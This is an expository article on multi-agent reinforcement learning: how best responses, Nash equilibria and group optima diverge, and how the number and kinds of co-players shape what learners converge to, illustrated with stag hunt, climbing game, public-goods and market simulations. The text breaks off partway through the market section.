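# How the strategies that reinforcement learning finds depend on which other agents are present

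## What does "optimal" mean when other agents are present?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the textbook case, one learner faces a world with fixed rules. But people often want to use the method where there are many agents, such as pricing programs in a market, self-driving cars on a road, or a hundred characters in a simulated village. There, each learner's reward depends on what the others do, so a strategy that works well alongside some agents may work badly alongside others. If the number or kinds of agents change, learning may settle on different behaviour. That behaviour can be the best available to each agent, given what the others are doing, and still leave all of them worse off than they could be.

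To judge the strategies that learners find, we need to know which strategies they could have found. The phrase "the optimal strategy" is clear enough for a single learner, but with several learners it has at least three meanings, and a strategy that is optimal in one sense may not be optimal in another.

### One learner

An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, for instance a program that sets a price. At each step the agent observes the situation (the *state*), takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its action may also change the state, and therefore the rewards available later. The agent's *policy*, which game theorists call a "strategy", is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The aim is a policy that maximizes expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts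 nine tenths as much as the same reward now. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between reinforcement learning and game theory, gives a small example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value V of stepping right from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a failed step leaves the agent in the middle cell one step later. V is therefore about 0.976. Going right from every cell is optimal, and this does not depend on any other agent.

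A learner does not know the 0.8 in advance and has to discover what works. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After each action, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The *learning rate* is the fraction of the distance the estimate moves. With a rate of 0.1, an old estimate of 2 and a target of 4 give a new estimate of 2.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another because it might otherwise never find out that a neglected action is better. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, note that Q-learning provably reaches the optimal values when states and actions are finite and the learning rate meets certain conditions.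 The proof also assumes that the rules of the environment do not change.

### Several learners

The standard model for several agents is the *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Unlike in the single-agent model, the world responds to the joint action, which is the list of every agent's actions at that step, and each agent receives its own reward. Du and colleagues call the other agents *co-players* and reserve "opponent" for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A co-player is any other agent whose actions affect an agent's rewards or situation, whether or not it intends to help or harm.

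What counts as optimal depends heavily on how the agents' rewards relate to each other. If all agents always receive the same reward, they are a team and share a goal, though they may still fail to reach it. If two agents have exactly opposite rewards, as in chess, the game is zero-sum. All other games are general-sum, including markets, traffic, and most systems whose agents have different owners. The three meanings of "optimal" can differ most in general-sum games.

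### Three meanings of "optimal"

A policy can be optimal against particular co-players. Let $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the expected total reward of agent $i$ when it uses policy $\pi_i$ and its co-players use the policies $\pi_{-i}$. A *best response* is any $\pi_i$ that maximizes $U_i$ while $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines the best response as a set, because several policies can tie. This meaning of "optimal" is the closest to the single-agent one. If the co-players' policies are fixed and depend only on the state, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the co-players are part of the environment, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the optimal policy of that process is a best response. If the co-players are also learning, the process keeps changing.

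A policy may also be optimal in the sense of belonging to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others. An equilibrium is stable because no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but it may still give the agents poor rewards. In a game from Garrido-Merchán, two agents choose among three actions and always receive the same reward as each other. They each receive 10 if they match on one action, 6 on another and 4 on the last, and either 0 or −20 if they don't match. All three matches are equilibria. Even agents with no conflict of interest can therefore converge to an equilibrium worth 4 when one worth 10 exists, so convergence alone doesn't show how well they did. Agents may also fail to find an equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if the agents may randomise, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement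 Learning* (2026) notes that computing one is intractable in general for general-sum games.

The remaining meaning of "optimal" applies to a group. The *group optimum* is the set of policies that gives a stated group of agents the highest total reward, and a single agent's policy is optimal in this sense if it is that agent's part of the set. Such a policy can be worthless if the other agents don't follow theirs. For example, an oarsman who rows as he would in the best crew only turns the boat in circles if nobody else rows.

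With only one agent, the three meanings of "optimal" coincide, which is probably why the field has used a single word for so long, even though it now needs a separate word for each.

### A stag hunt in a large population

The stag hunt is a game based on Rousseau's remark about hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, though any of them might leave to chase a passing hare. The payoffs used here come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). If both hunters go for the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

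Suppose members of a large population play the game in random pairs, and a share $p$ of them hunt stag. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability $p$ and so earns $4p$ on average. A hare hunter always earns 3. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if $4p > 3$, meaning more than three quarters of the population hunt stag.

| Share hunting stag | Stag pays | Hare pays | Average over everyone |
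|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3 | 2.86 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3 | 3.16 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |

Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, because each hunter gets 4 and one who switched to hare would get 3. Everyone hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because each hunter gets 3 and one who switched to stag would get 0. (A population with exactly 75% stag hunters is a third, because the two choices tie, but the smallest change in the share breaks the tie.) A population of learners can end up in either of the first two, depending on where it starts.

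When 70% of the population hunt stag, whether hunting stag is optimal depends on the definition. It is not a best response, because it pays 2.8 on average and hunting hare pays 3. But it is part of an equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag, and that equilibrium is also the group optimum, because no other pattern of play averages 4. All of these answers are correct, and someone who reports only that "the optimal strategy is hare" has chosen the best-response definition without saying so.

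The same case also shows where the divergence comes from. At 70%, a hare hunter who switches to stag loses 0.2 on average. The partner gains 2.8 on average, because 70% of partners are stag hunters, who now get 4 instead of 0. The switch therefore raises the total by 2.6, but an agent that learns only from its own reward is influenced only by its 0.2 loss.

The exact threshold depends on the payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's version, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and the threshold falls to two thirds. With Skyrms's payoffs, a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and puts the odds at even, should hunt hare, because the expected payoff is 3 for hare and 2 for stag. That is why Skyrms wrote that reaching the better equilibrium takes "a measure of trust".

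### Who counts as the group

To define a group optimum, someone must choose who belongs to the group and how to add up their rewards, whereas a best response and an equilibrium follow from the rewards alone.

Suppose we add a farmer to the stag hunt, and a pair of hunters who catch a stag trample the farmer's crop, lowering the farmer's payoff by 3. If we count only the hunters, hunting stag is best for the group, with a total payoff of 8 against 6 for hunting hare. If we also count the farmer, the total for stag falls to 5 and hunting hare is best. The hunters' rewards, best responses and equilibria are the same in both cases. Similarly, the prices that maximise sellers' joint profit in a market are rarely the ones an observer would choose after counting the buyers too.

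Membership in the group can be a matter of degree. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) gives each agent a weight in the group's welfare, and calls an equilibrium optimal if no other equilibrium has higher weighted welfare. If the farmer has a weight of one half, the weighted welfare of hunting stag is 6.5, which is again higher than that of hunting hare. Hare comes out ahead if the farmer's weight is above two thirds, and data about hunting can't determine which weight is right.

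Summing all rewards is only one way to measure how well a group does. Du and colleagues also list the reward of the worst-off agent, a measure they take from the philosopher John Rawls, and measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient. These measures can disagree in the stag hunt. A population with 80% stag hunters averages 3.16, compared with 3 for an all-hare population. But in any one round, 16% of its members hunt stag, meet a hare hunter and get nothing, so the all-hare population does better when measured by the worst-off member in each round. Researchers usually use the total, mostly because it is simple. When the number of agents varies, the average per agent is safer, since a larger group can have a larger total even if every member gets less.

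### Two ways a group can fall short

The standard measure of how much a group loses when each agent looks after itself is the *price of anarchy*, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that the group loses nothing from selfish choice once the agents are at an equilibrium. In games with rewards instead of costs, it is the best possible total reward divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the stag hunt, that is 4 divided by 3, or about 1.33.

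That single number covers two different problems. Sometimes the equilibrium itself is bad for the group, and no better one exists. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example, but a hawk-dove game that Garrido-Merchán works through fits the random-meeting population better. Two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each, a hawk takes it all from a dove, and two hawks fight and lose 1 each on average after injuries. A hawk does better than a dove in a population of doves, but worse in a population of hawks. The only equilibrium is half hawks and half doves, where everyone averages 0.5, compared with 1 in a population of doves. Even perfect learners would end up at 0.5, because nothing better is stable.

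At other times a good equilibrium exists but learning does not reach it. In the all-hare population, each hunter is doing the best it can given what the others do, yet another equilibrium would give every hunter a third more reward. Learners can also miss a good equilibrium by cycling among policies without ever settling on one.

Garrido-Merchán suggests that a shortfall equal to the price of anarchy is "the system working as specified", and that only a larger one is a learning failure. This rule of thumb seems too lenient. The all-hare population falls short by exactly the price of anarchy, so the rule would not count it as a learning failure, even though the only problem is that the hunters ended up at the worse of two equilibria. The same monograph offers a better measure, the *price of stability*, which compares the best possible total with the total at the *best* equilibrium. This ratio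 is 4/4 = 1 in the stag hunt, so the rewards cause none of the loss there, and 1/0.5 = 2 in the hawk-dove population, where they cause all of it.

If even the best equilibrium is bad, a better selfish learning algorithm will not help, and someone has to change the rewards or the rules, or build agents that optimize for more than their own reward. If a good equilibrium exists but learning missed it, the rewards may not need to change, and a different starting point or some way for the agents to coordinate may be enough.

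### Composition

The best responses, the equilibria and the group optimum all depend on which agents are present. *Composition* means how many agents there are, what kinds they are and in what proportions. Kinds differ in whether the agents learn or follow fixed rules, what rewards they receive and how fast they learn. The table above shows the effect of proportions, but the number and kinds of agents can matter just as much.

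Skyrms illustrates the effect of group size with David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand hardly could. Suppose the stag escapes unless every hunter stays at his post, and success still pays 4 each. With two hunters, each must be more than 75% sure that the other will stay. In a party of ten, each hunter needs to be about 97% sure of each of the nine others, and in a party of a thousand, about 99.97%. Both equilibria exist at any group size, but the better one requires more confidence in each of the others as the group grows.

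The kinds of agents present can even remove an equilibrium altogether. If 30% of the large population always hunts hare, stag pays only 2.8 even when everyone else hunts it. Hare pays 3, so the stag-hunting equilibrium disappears. All-hare also becomes the group optimum, because the population would average only 2.86 if everyone else hunted stag. If only 10% always hunt hare, stag pays 3.6 when everyone else hunts it, and both equilibria remain. If instead 80% always hunt stag, stag pays the remaining 20% at least 3.2, so the all-hare equilibrium disappears.

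Agents with different rewards can have the same effect as agents with fixed rules. A hunter who gets a reward of 5 for a hare will never do better by hunting the stag, however much that hunter learns. Learning rates, by contrast, don't change the underlying game's best responses, equilibria or group optimum. They can only affect which equilibrium the learners reach, or whether they reach one.

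## Why does what an agent learns depend on the other agents?

The simplest way to train several agents is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method on its own rewards and treats the others as part of its environment. In a stag hunt, an independent learner has no model of the other hunters. It goes for the stag and sometimes gets a reward of 4 and sometimes gets nothing. The other hunters' choices determine how often each happens, so what the agent learns depends on them.

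### Averaging over the co-players

Suppose for now that the co-players have fixed policies. In state $s$, agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, and the co-players take the joint action $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$. The world then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$. If we average over everything the co-players might do, we get the transition probabilities and rewards that agent $i$ actually faces:

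$$\bar{P}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$\bar{R}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same components to define the transition probabilities and rewards that one agent faces. The co-players' actions don't appear on the left-hand sides of the formulas, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but their policy $\pi_{-i}$ still appears on the right. Changing that policy changes the transition probabilities and rewards, which gives the agent a new learning problem. The stag hunt has only one state, so only the reward formula matters there, and it gives the earlier values of $4p$ for stag and 3 for hare.

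The corridor from the previous section shows how a co-player can change the best action by changing the transition probabilities. A step to the right succeeded with probability 0.8. Suppose this is because a co-player blocks the way at random a fifth of the time, and the middle cell also has a side exit that gives an immediate reward of 0.95. Going right has a value of about 0.976, so the agent should ignore the exit. If the co-player starts blocking the way half the time, the value of going right satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.909. The agent should now take the exit, although the corridor and its rewards have not changed.

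The formulas assume that co-players react only to the current state and that the agent can see that state. If co-players remember earlier events, or the agent sees only part of the state, the same observation can lead to different results depending on what came before. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore makes an agent's predictions depend on its whole history of observations. An agent can treat its co-players' average behavior as part of the environment (the "collapsed" view) or try to model each co-player separately. The collapsed view takes much less computation when there are many agents. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* that an independent learner's task doesn't get bigger as the number of other agents grows.

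### Situations that never come up

The formulas give the result of every action in every state, but an agent learns only from the states it reaches. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) count visits to a state with $\eta(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. They note that this count depends on all the agents' policies. A chess program that trains only against beginners will reach few of the endgames that strong players reach, however long it trains.

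Rewards can be out of reach in the same way. Suppose every hunter currently prefers hare and tries stag at random 5% of the time. With two hunters, both go for the stag in one round out of 400. If a party has ten hunters and all of them must go for the stag to catch it, they catch it about once in ten trillion rounds. The game still offers a reward of 4 for the stag, but in practice no learner in the party will ever receive it.

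### When co-players are learning too

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write the Q-learning update from the previous section as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state.

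For a single learner, this update provably leads to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks slowly. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the usual definition of "slowly", which is that the learning rates add up to infinity while the sum of their squares stays finite. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad start, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of luck die out.

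Learning co-players violate the proof's assumption that the environment's rules don't change. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, warns that independent learners may therefore fail to converge, although they often do well enough in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that even after an agent stops learning, its rewards can rise or fall as its co-players update their policies.

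A shrinking learning rate can even do harm when the problem changes. Suppose a hunter uses a learning rate of $1/n$ on its $n$th stag hunt. This meets the conditions above and makes the estimate a plain average of all the hunter's past rewards from stag. After 1,000 hunts in a population with 90% stag hunters, the estimate is about 3.6. Then the share of stag hunters drops to 50%, and stag yields only 2 on average. The hunter will need about 600 more stag hunts before its estimate falls below the 3 that hare yields. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, five would be enough on average. But with a constant rate, the estimate never stops reacting to luck. Two empty-handed hunts in a row would take it from 3.6 to about 2.9, and the hunter would switch to hare even though 90% of the population still hunted stag.

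### Which equilibrium learners reach

The *basin of attraction* of an outcome is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. In our stag hunt, hunting stag pays more than hunting hare when over 75% of the population hunts stag. Suppose learners gradually shift towards whichever choice currently pays more. If the share of stag hunters starts above 75%, each shift towards stag makes hunting stag pay more, so everyone ends up doing it, while the same feedback leads everyone to hare if the share starts below 75%.

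Now suppose a share $f$ of the population always hunts stag and only the rest learn. If half of the learners start by hunting stag, the total share of stag hunters is $f + (1-f)/2$, which exceeds three quarters only if $f$ is more than one half. More generally, the total starts above three quarters only if the share of learners who start by hunting stag is more than $(0.75 - f)/(1 - f)$.

| Share that always hunts stag | Learners move to stag if they start above | Where fifty-fifty learners end up |
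|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | Hare |
| 25% | 67% | Hare |
| 40% | 58% | Hare |
| 50% | 50% | Exact tie |
| 60% | 38% | Stag |

If 40% of the population are fixed stag hunters and the rest are learners who start out choosing stag half the time, 70% of the population hunts stag at first. Stag then pays 2.8, which is less than hare pays, so the learners all drift to hare and the population's average payoff ends up at 2.44. If 60% are fixed stag hunters, 80% of the population hunts stag at first, and everyone ends up hunting stag and getting 4. If new learners who start on stag replace the fixed hunters after the others have settled, everyone keeps hunting stag, because everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium. The agents present early in training can therefore affect behaviour long after they have left.

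Fixed hare hunters have a stronger effect. Once they make up more than a quarter of the population, stag hunting is no longer an equilibrium for the learners, so no starting point leads them to it. At 20%, it is still an equilibrium, but about 94% of the learners would have to start on stag to reach it. Learners who start at fifty-fifty reach the better outcome only if a majority of the population is committed to stag, whereas a minority committed to hare can rule that outcome out.

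### The climbing and penalty games

A learner in the stag hunt might seem to fail because it doesn't know about the other hunters. Claus and Boutilier tested whether knowing about a partner helps. They compared independent learners with *joint-action learners*, which store a value for each combination of their own action and their partner's, and predict the partner's next action from how often it has chosen each action. Both agents received the same reward, so they had no conflict of interest. The table shows their shared reward in the *climbing game*.

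| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome, which pays 11, is for both to play 1. But early in training each agent's partner acts almost at random. Against a random partner, A averages about −6.3 from action 1, −7.7 from action 2 and 3.7 from action 3. B's best action is also 3, at about 1.7. Both agents therefore start with action 3, which pays 5. With A on 3, B finds that action 2 pays 6 and switches. A then finds that action 2 pays 7 and switches as well. They stay there because if either agent tries action 1 alone, both get −30. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiments moved from 5 to 6 to 7 in this way and did not reach 11.

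Once B is playing action 2, A should move to action 1 only if B switches to action 1 more than about 77% of the time, assuming B plays only those two actions. So the outcome 11, where both agents play action 1, is an equilibrium, but its basin of attraction is small and random exploration starts far outside it.

In the *penalty game*, two agents each get 10 if both play 1 or both play 3, and 2 if both play 2. If one plays 1 and the other plays 3, they get a penalty $k$, which is zero or negative. All other combinations give 0. With a partner that chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 each average $(10 + k)/3$ and action 2 averages 2/3, so action 2 looks best when $k$ is below −8. In experiments with 100 trials per setting, Claus and Boutilier found that a larger penalty made the learners less likely to reach the reward of 10. With a penalty of −100, they were almost certain to end up with the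 reward of 2.

The joint-action learners did only slightly better than the independent ones. They had learned that a combination worth 10 or 11 existed, but they still chose the action with the highest expected reward given what they predicted their partner would do. That expected reward is nearly the same as the average an independent learner computes from its own rewards. Lyu and colleagues later proved a similar result for a popular modern design in which each agent's policy trains with the help of a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward. If the critics work from full histories, a critic that sees what every agent sees and does pushes each agent's policy in the same direction, on average, as a critic that sees only what that agent sees and does, so the extra information does not by itself fix coordination failures.

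Claus and Boutilier found that some optimism helped. They had joint-action learners give some weight to the best reward that each action could bring if the partner cooperated. When the learners combined this with their beliefs about the partner, they reached the reward of 10 in the penalty game every time. Pure optimism did badly because the game has two ways to earn 10, and neither agent had a reason to prefer the one its partner was trying.

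More recent methods have the same problem. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic method earned 275 per episode in the climbing game, while three other methods earned between 150 and 175. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with 25 rounds per episode. If the same length applies here, the optimistic method earned 11 per round and the others earned 6 to 7. In the penalty game, all four methods reached the best score when there was no penalty, but only the optimistic one did when the penalty was −25 or worse. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test because many algorithms settle for its safer outcomes. Optimism can fail when rewards are partly random, because the best result an action ever gave may have been luck.

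### Learning to hunt on a grid

Agents in a simulated world have to learn how to catch a stag, not just choose to hunt it. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, placed two agents, a stag and two plants on a five-by-five grid. Each agent got 25 if both reached the stag together, −1 if it reached the stag alone, and 2 for reaching a plant. The researchers made eight variants by combining fixed or random starting places for the agents, a fixed or random starting place for the stag, and a stag that either moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. They trained independent learners five times in each variant.

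In five variants, the agents learned to hunt much of the time. In the other three, they almost always went for the plants and rarely got a combined reward above 4, when a joint hunt would have given them 50. The stag wandered at random in all three. Longer training and different settings for the learning method didn't help.

The agents could learn a better policy, however. The researchers first trained them for 500 rounds of updates with no reward for plants and a small penalty for every step. When the researchers restored the reward for plants and removed the penalty, the agents kept hunting and earned far more reward than foraging could provide. The final reward rules were the same as before, but the agents now began training under them in a different basin of attraction.

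Yasir and colleagues describe this as learners choosing the safer of two equilibria, as in the ordinary stag hunt, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. With rewards of 25, 2 and −1, an agent should hunt if its partner does so more than about 12% of the time, so agents who start at fifty-fifty should easily end up hunting. The threshold is still only about 19% if we use the average rewards that trained hunters and foragers earned in the most random variant. The agents probably had too few successful hunts to learn from, because two untrained agents seldom land on a wandering stag at the same moment, while the plants stay where they are. Another test supports this. A single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward did about as badly in the same three variants, even though it did not depend on a separate co-player.

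### Changing who learns

One way to see how co-players change what an agent learns is to keep the world the same and change which agents learn. Zhang and Zhao (October 2026) did this in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*. They put 448 "cooperators" and 192 "defectors" on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone on the patch consumes and that slowly spreads to neighbouring patches. If a patch has resource level $\varphi$ and $n$ agents, a cooperator there earns $7\varphi - 1 - n/20$ per unit of time and a defector earns $6\varphi - n/20$. Agents can't change type. They learn only whether to stay, move left or move right, based on rough readings of their own patch and its two neighbours.

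Each learner used Q-learning with its own table of values and made about 80,000 decisions in training. Agents that didn't learn moved at random. Zhang and Zhao then froze the policies and measured the total payoff, averaging over ten training runs for each condition. They also measured how tightly the cooperators clustered, on a scale where random placement scores about 1.

| Who learns | Clustering of cooperators | Total payoff |
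|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.94 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 0.94 | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate (0.05) | 7.9 | 1,977 |
| Both, cooperators at 0.05 and defectors at 0.0125 | 22.6 | 1,599 |

Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches. Since cooperators also produce the resource, each arrival helped keep the patch rich and attracted more of them. But total production is the same wherever the cooperators stand, so crowding together added little. When only cooperators learned, the total benefit from the resource rose from 2,998 to 3,066, while the total cost of crowding rose from 352 to 858. The average cooperator's payoff fell from 3.38 to 3.23, so the learners did worse than if they had moved at random. The totals imply that the defectors' average payoff fell much further, from about 3.6 to about 1.6, although their behaviour hadn't changed.

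Zhang and Zhao also swapped partners after training, which separates what the cooperators had learned from what the defectors were doing at the time. When placed with randomly moving defectors, cooperators that had trained alongside learning defectors scored 11.0 for clustering, compared with 24.7 for cooperators that had trained with random movers. So the training partners had changed the cooperators' policies. Trained defectors reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among the cooperators they had trained with, but raised it from 24.7 to 45.6 among those trained with random movers, where the total payoff fell to 883. We therefore can't call the defectors' policy good or bad for the group without specifying which cooperators are present.

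The losses also depended on learning rates and were largest when cooperators learned fast and defectors slowly. In some of those runs, the clusters travelled around the ring as bands, because most agents had come to prefer the same direction even though left and right were equivalent. These results come after a fixed amount of training and may not be equilibria. In longer runs, three per condition, the total payoff when both types learned at the same rate fell to 1,587. This was below the 1,731 for cooperators learning alone, reversing the ranking in the table. The loss compared with random movement was more robust, appearing at every tested combination of learning rates in which cooperators learned.

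The loss occurred because each agent's reward left out the crowding it imposed on others. Zhang and Zhao retrained the agents with a toll equal to the harm from that crowding, but measured the total payoff without the toll. When both types learned at the same rate, the total rose from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as with random movement. When only cooperators learned, the toll recovered about 63% of the loss.

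### When learning never settles

Learning can also cycle without settling on a strategy. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to play tails. The first then learns to play tails too, the second switches to heads, and the first follows. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, but each keeps adapting to the other's latest habit. Some learning methods guarantee that average play over time approaches an equilibrium in games like this, even while the policies keep changing.

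Learning can also be *chaotic*, meaning it never repeats and tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction is impossible. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two players with two actions each. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) generated two-player games with many actions and random payoffs. The players' strategies settled down, cycled or moved chaotically, depending on the conditions.

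Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this to any number of players. In their model, each player keeps a score for every action and usually picks actions with high scores. The *memory-loss rate* $\alpha$ is the fraction of each old score that the player forgets every round (here it isn't a learning rate), and the *intensity of choice* $\beta$ is how strongly the player favours high scores. When different players' payoffs are unrelated and there are very many actions, learning with $p$ players settles at a single stable point only if

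$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The ratio must be above 1.65 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. So as the number of players grows, they must forget faster or choose less sharply if they are to settle down.

Below the threshold, learning is usually chaotic if the players' payoffs tend to move in opposite directions. In some chaotic runs, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. If the payoffs tend to rise and fall together, learning settles at one of many possible points, and which one depends on the starting point, as in the stag hunt. Adding players therefore makes learning less predictable for both rivals and teammates.

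This result may not apply to every large population, because the formula assumes random payoffs and a game in which everyone affects everyone else. The simulations had at most five players, because the payoff table grows quickly as players are added, and their results matched the theory less closely when there were few actions. Real games have more structure than these random games, which can make them easier to learn.

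### When learning is sure to converge

Claus and Boutilier showed that in games with shared rewards, both of their kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The guarantee requires that the learning rate shrink as described above, that every action keep some chance of being chosen, and that exploration fade toward zero over time. They warned that the guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games, because moving away from a bad pattern of play takes longer and longer as exploration fades.

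If agents never stop exploring, enough exploration can guarantee convergence in a much wider range of games. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied a continuous-time version of Q-learning on networks, where each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours. An agent with exploration rate $T$ chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, so a higher $T$ makes its choices more random. They proved that learning converges to a single outcome if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

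$$T > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\, d$$

where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has and $\delta$ measures the strength of the interactions. On a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so the required exploration is the same for ten agents as for a million. If everyone plays with everyone, it grows with the size of the population. This qualifies the result of Sanders and colleagues, since more agents need not make learning less stable if each interacts with only a few others. And if every pair plays a zero-sum game, $\delta$ is zero and any positive amount of exploration is enough.

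This theorem guarantees convergence to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which agents favour better actions but still choose partly at random. For two players in our stag hunt, $\delta$ is about 10.2, so the theorem requires an exploration rate above 5.1. At that rate, each player hunts stag about 44% of the time and gets about 2.45 on average, less than the 3 that both would get by always hunting hare. Less exploration might also be enough for convergence, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. But in this example, so much exploration makes learning predictable by eliminating both of the equilibria that the hunters might have wanted.

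Another way to prove convergence is to assume more about the game and less about exploration. In a *potential game*, a single quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own reward by changing its policy, so self-interested agents all push that quantity upwards. Games with shared rewards are the simplest example. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, proved convergence for large populations in weighted versions of potential games and zero-sum games. Their agents track regret, which is how much better each action would have done, and favour actions with higher regret. Agents that start with very different policies become alike over time, but in simulations of games with several equilibria, the initial variety seemed to affect which equilibrium they reached.

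These proofs all concern agents that play the same game repeatedly in a world whose state doesn't change. The states of the grid and the ring of patches do change, so Zhang and Zhao don't assume that their agents' learning converges.

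## What happens in a simulated market when more of the firms learn?

Some economists simulate whole economies in which every firm and household follows a fixed, hand-written rule. These *agent-based models* are useful for studying how the mix of agents affects behavior, because a researcher can replace rule-following firms with learners one at a time and change nothing else. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, used an existing model with 1,000 workers, one bank, 20 firms that make machinery and 100 firms that make consumer goods. They replaced 1 to 20 of the consumer-goods firms with Q-learning firms.

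### How the market works

In each period, every consumer-goods firm sets a price and decides how much to produce. It can't store unsold goods. Each shopper visits a few firms at random and buys from the cheapest one first. If that firm runs out before the shopper has spent the whole budget, the shopper moves on to the next cheapest. The researchers varied the number of firms each shopper visits from 2 to 10, and this number determines how hard the firms must compete.

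A rule-following firm checks whether it sold out and whether its price was above or below the market average. If it sold out at a low price, it raises the price a little, and if it had unsold goods at a high price, it lowers the price. If it sold out even at a high price, it produces more, and if it had unsold goods even at a low price, it produces less.

A learning firm sees the same two things: how its price compares with the average and how its output compares with demand. It then chooses the percentages by which to change its price and output. Its reward is its profit after inflation, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. The learners trained for 100 episodes of 5,000 periods each. At first they chose at random, and each episode had a tenth fewer random choices than the last, until only 1% were random. Brusatin and colleagues then measured the results over 20 test episodes.

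They trained the learners in two ways. With a *shared policy*, all learners used and updated a single table of values. With *separate policies*, each learner had its own table, as in the independent learning of the previous section.

### Three strategies

When only one firm learned, its strategy depended on how many firms the shoppers compared. It produced very little and charged extremely high prices when they compared only two, but when they compared five, it priced just below its competitors, produced a lot and took a large share of the market. The strategy changed when shoppers compared around three firms.

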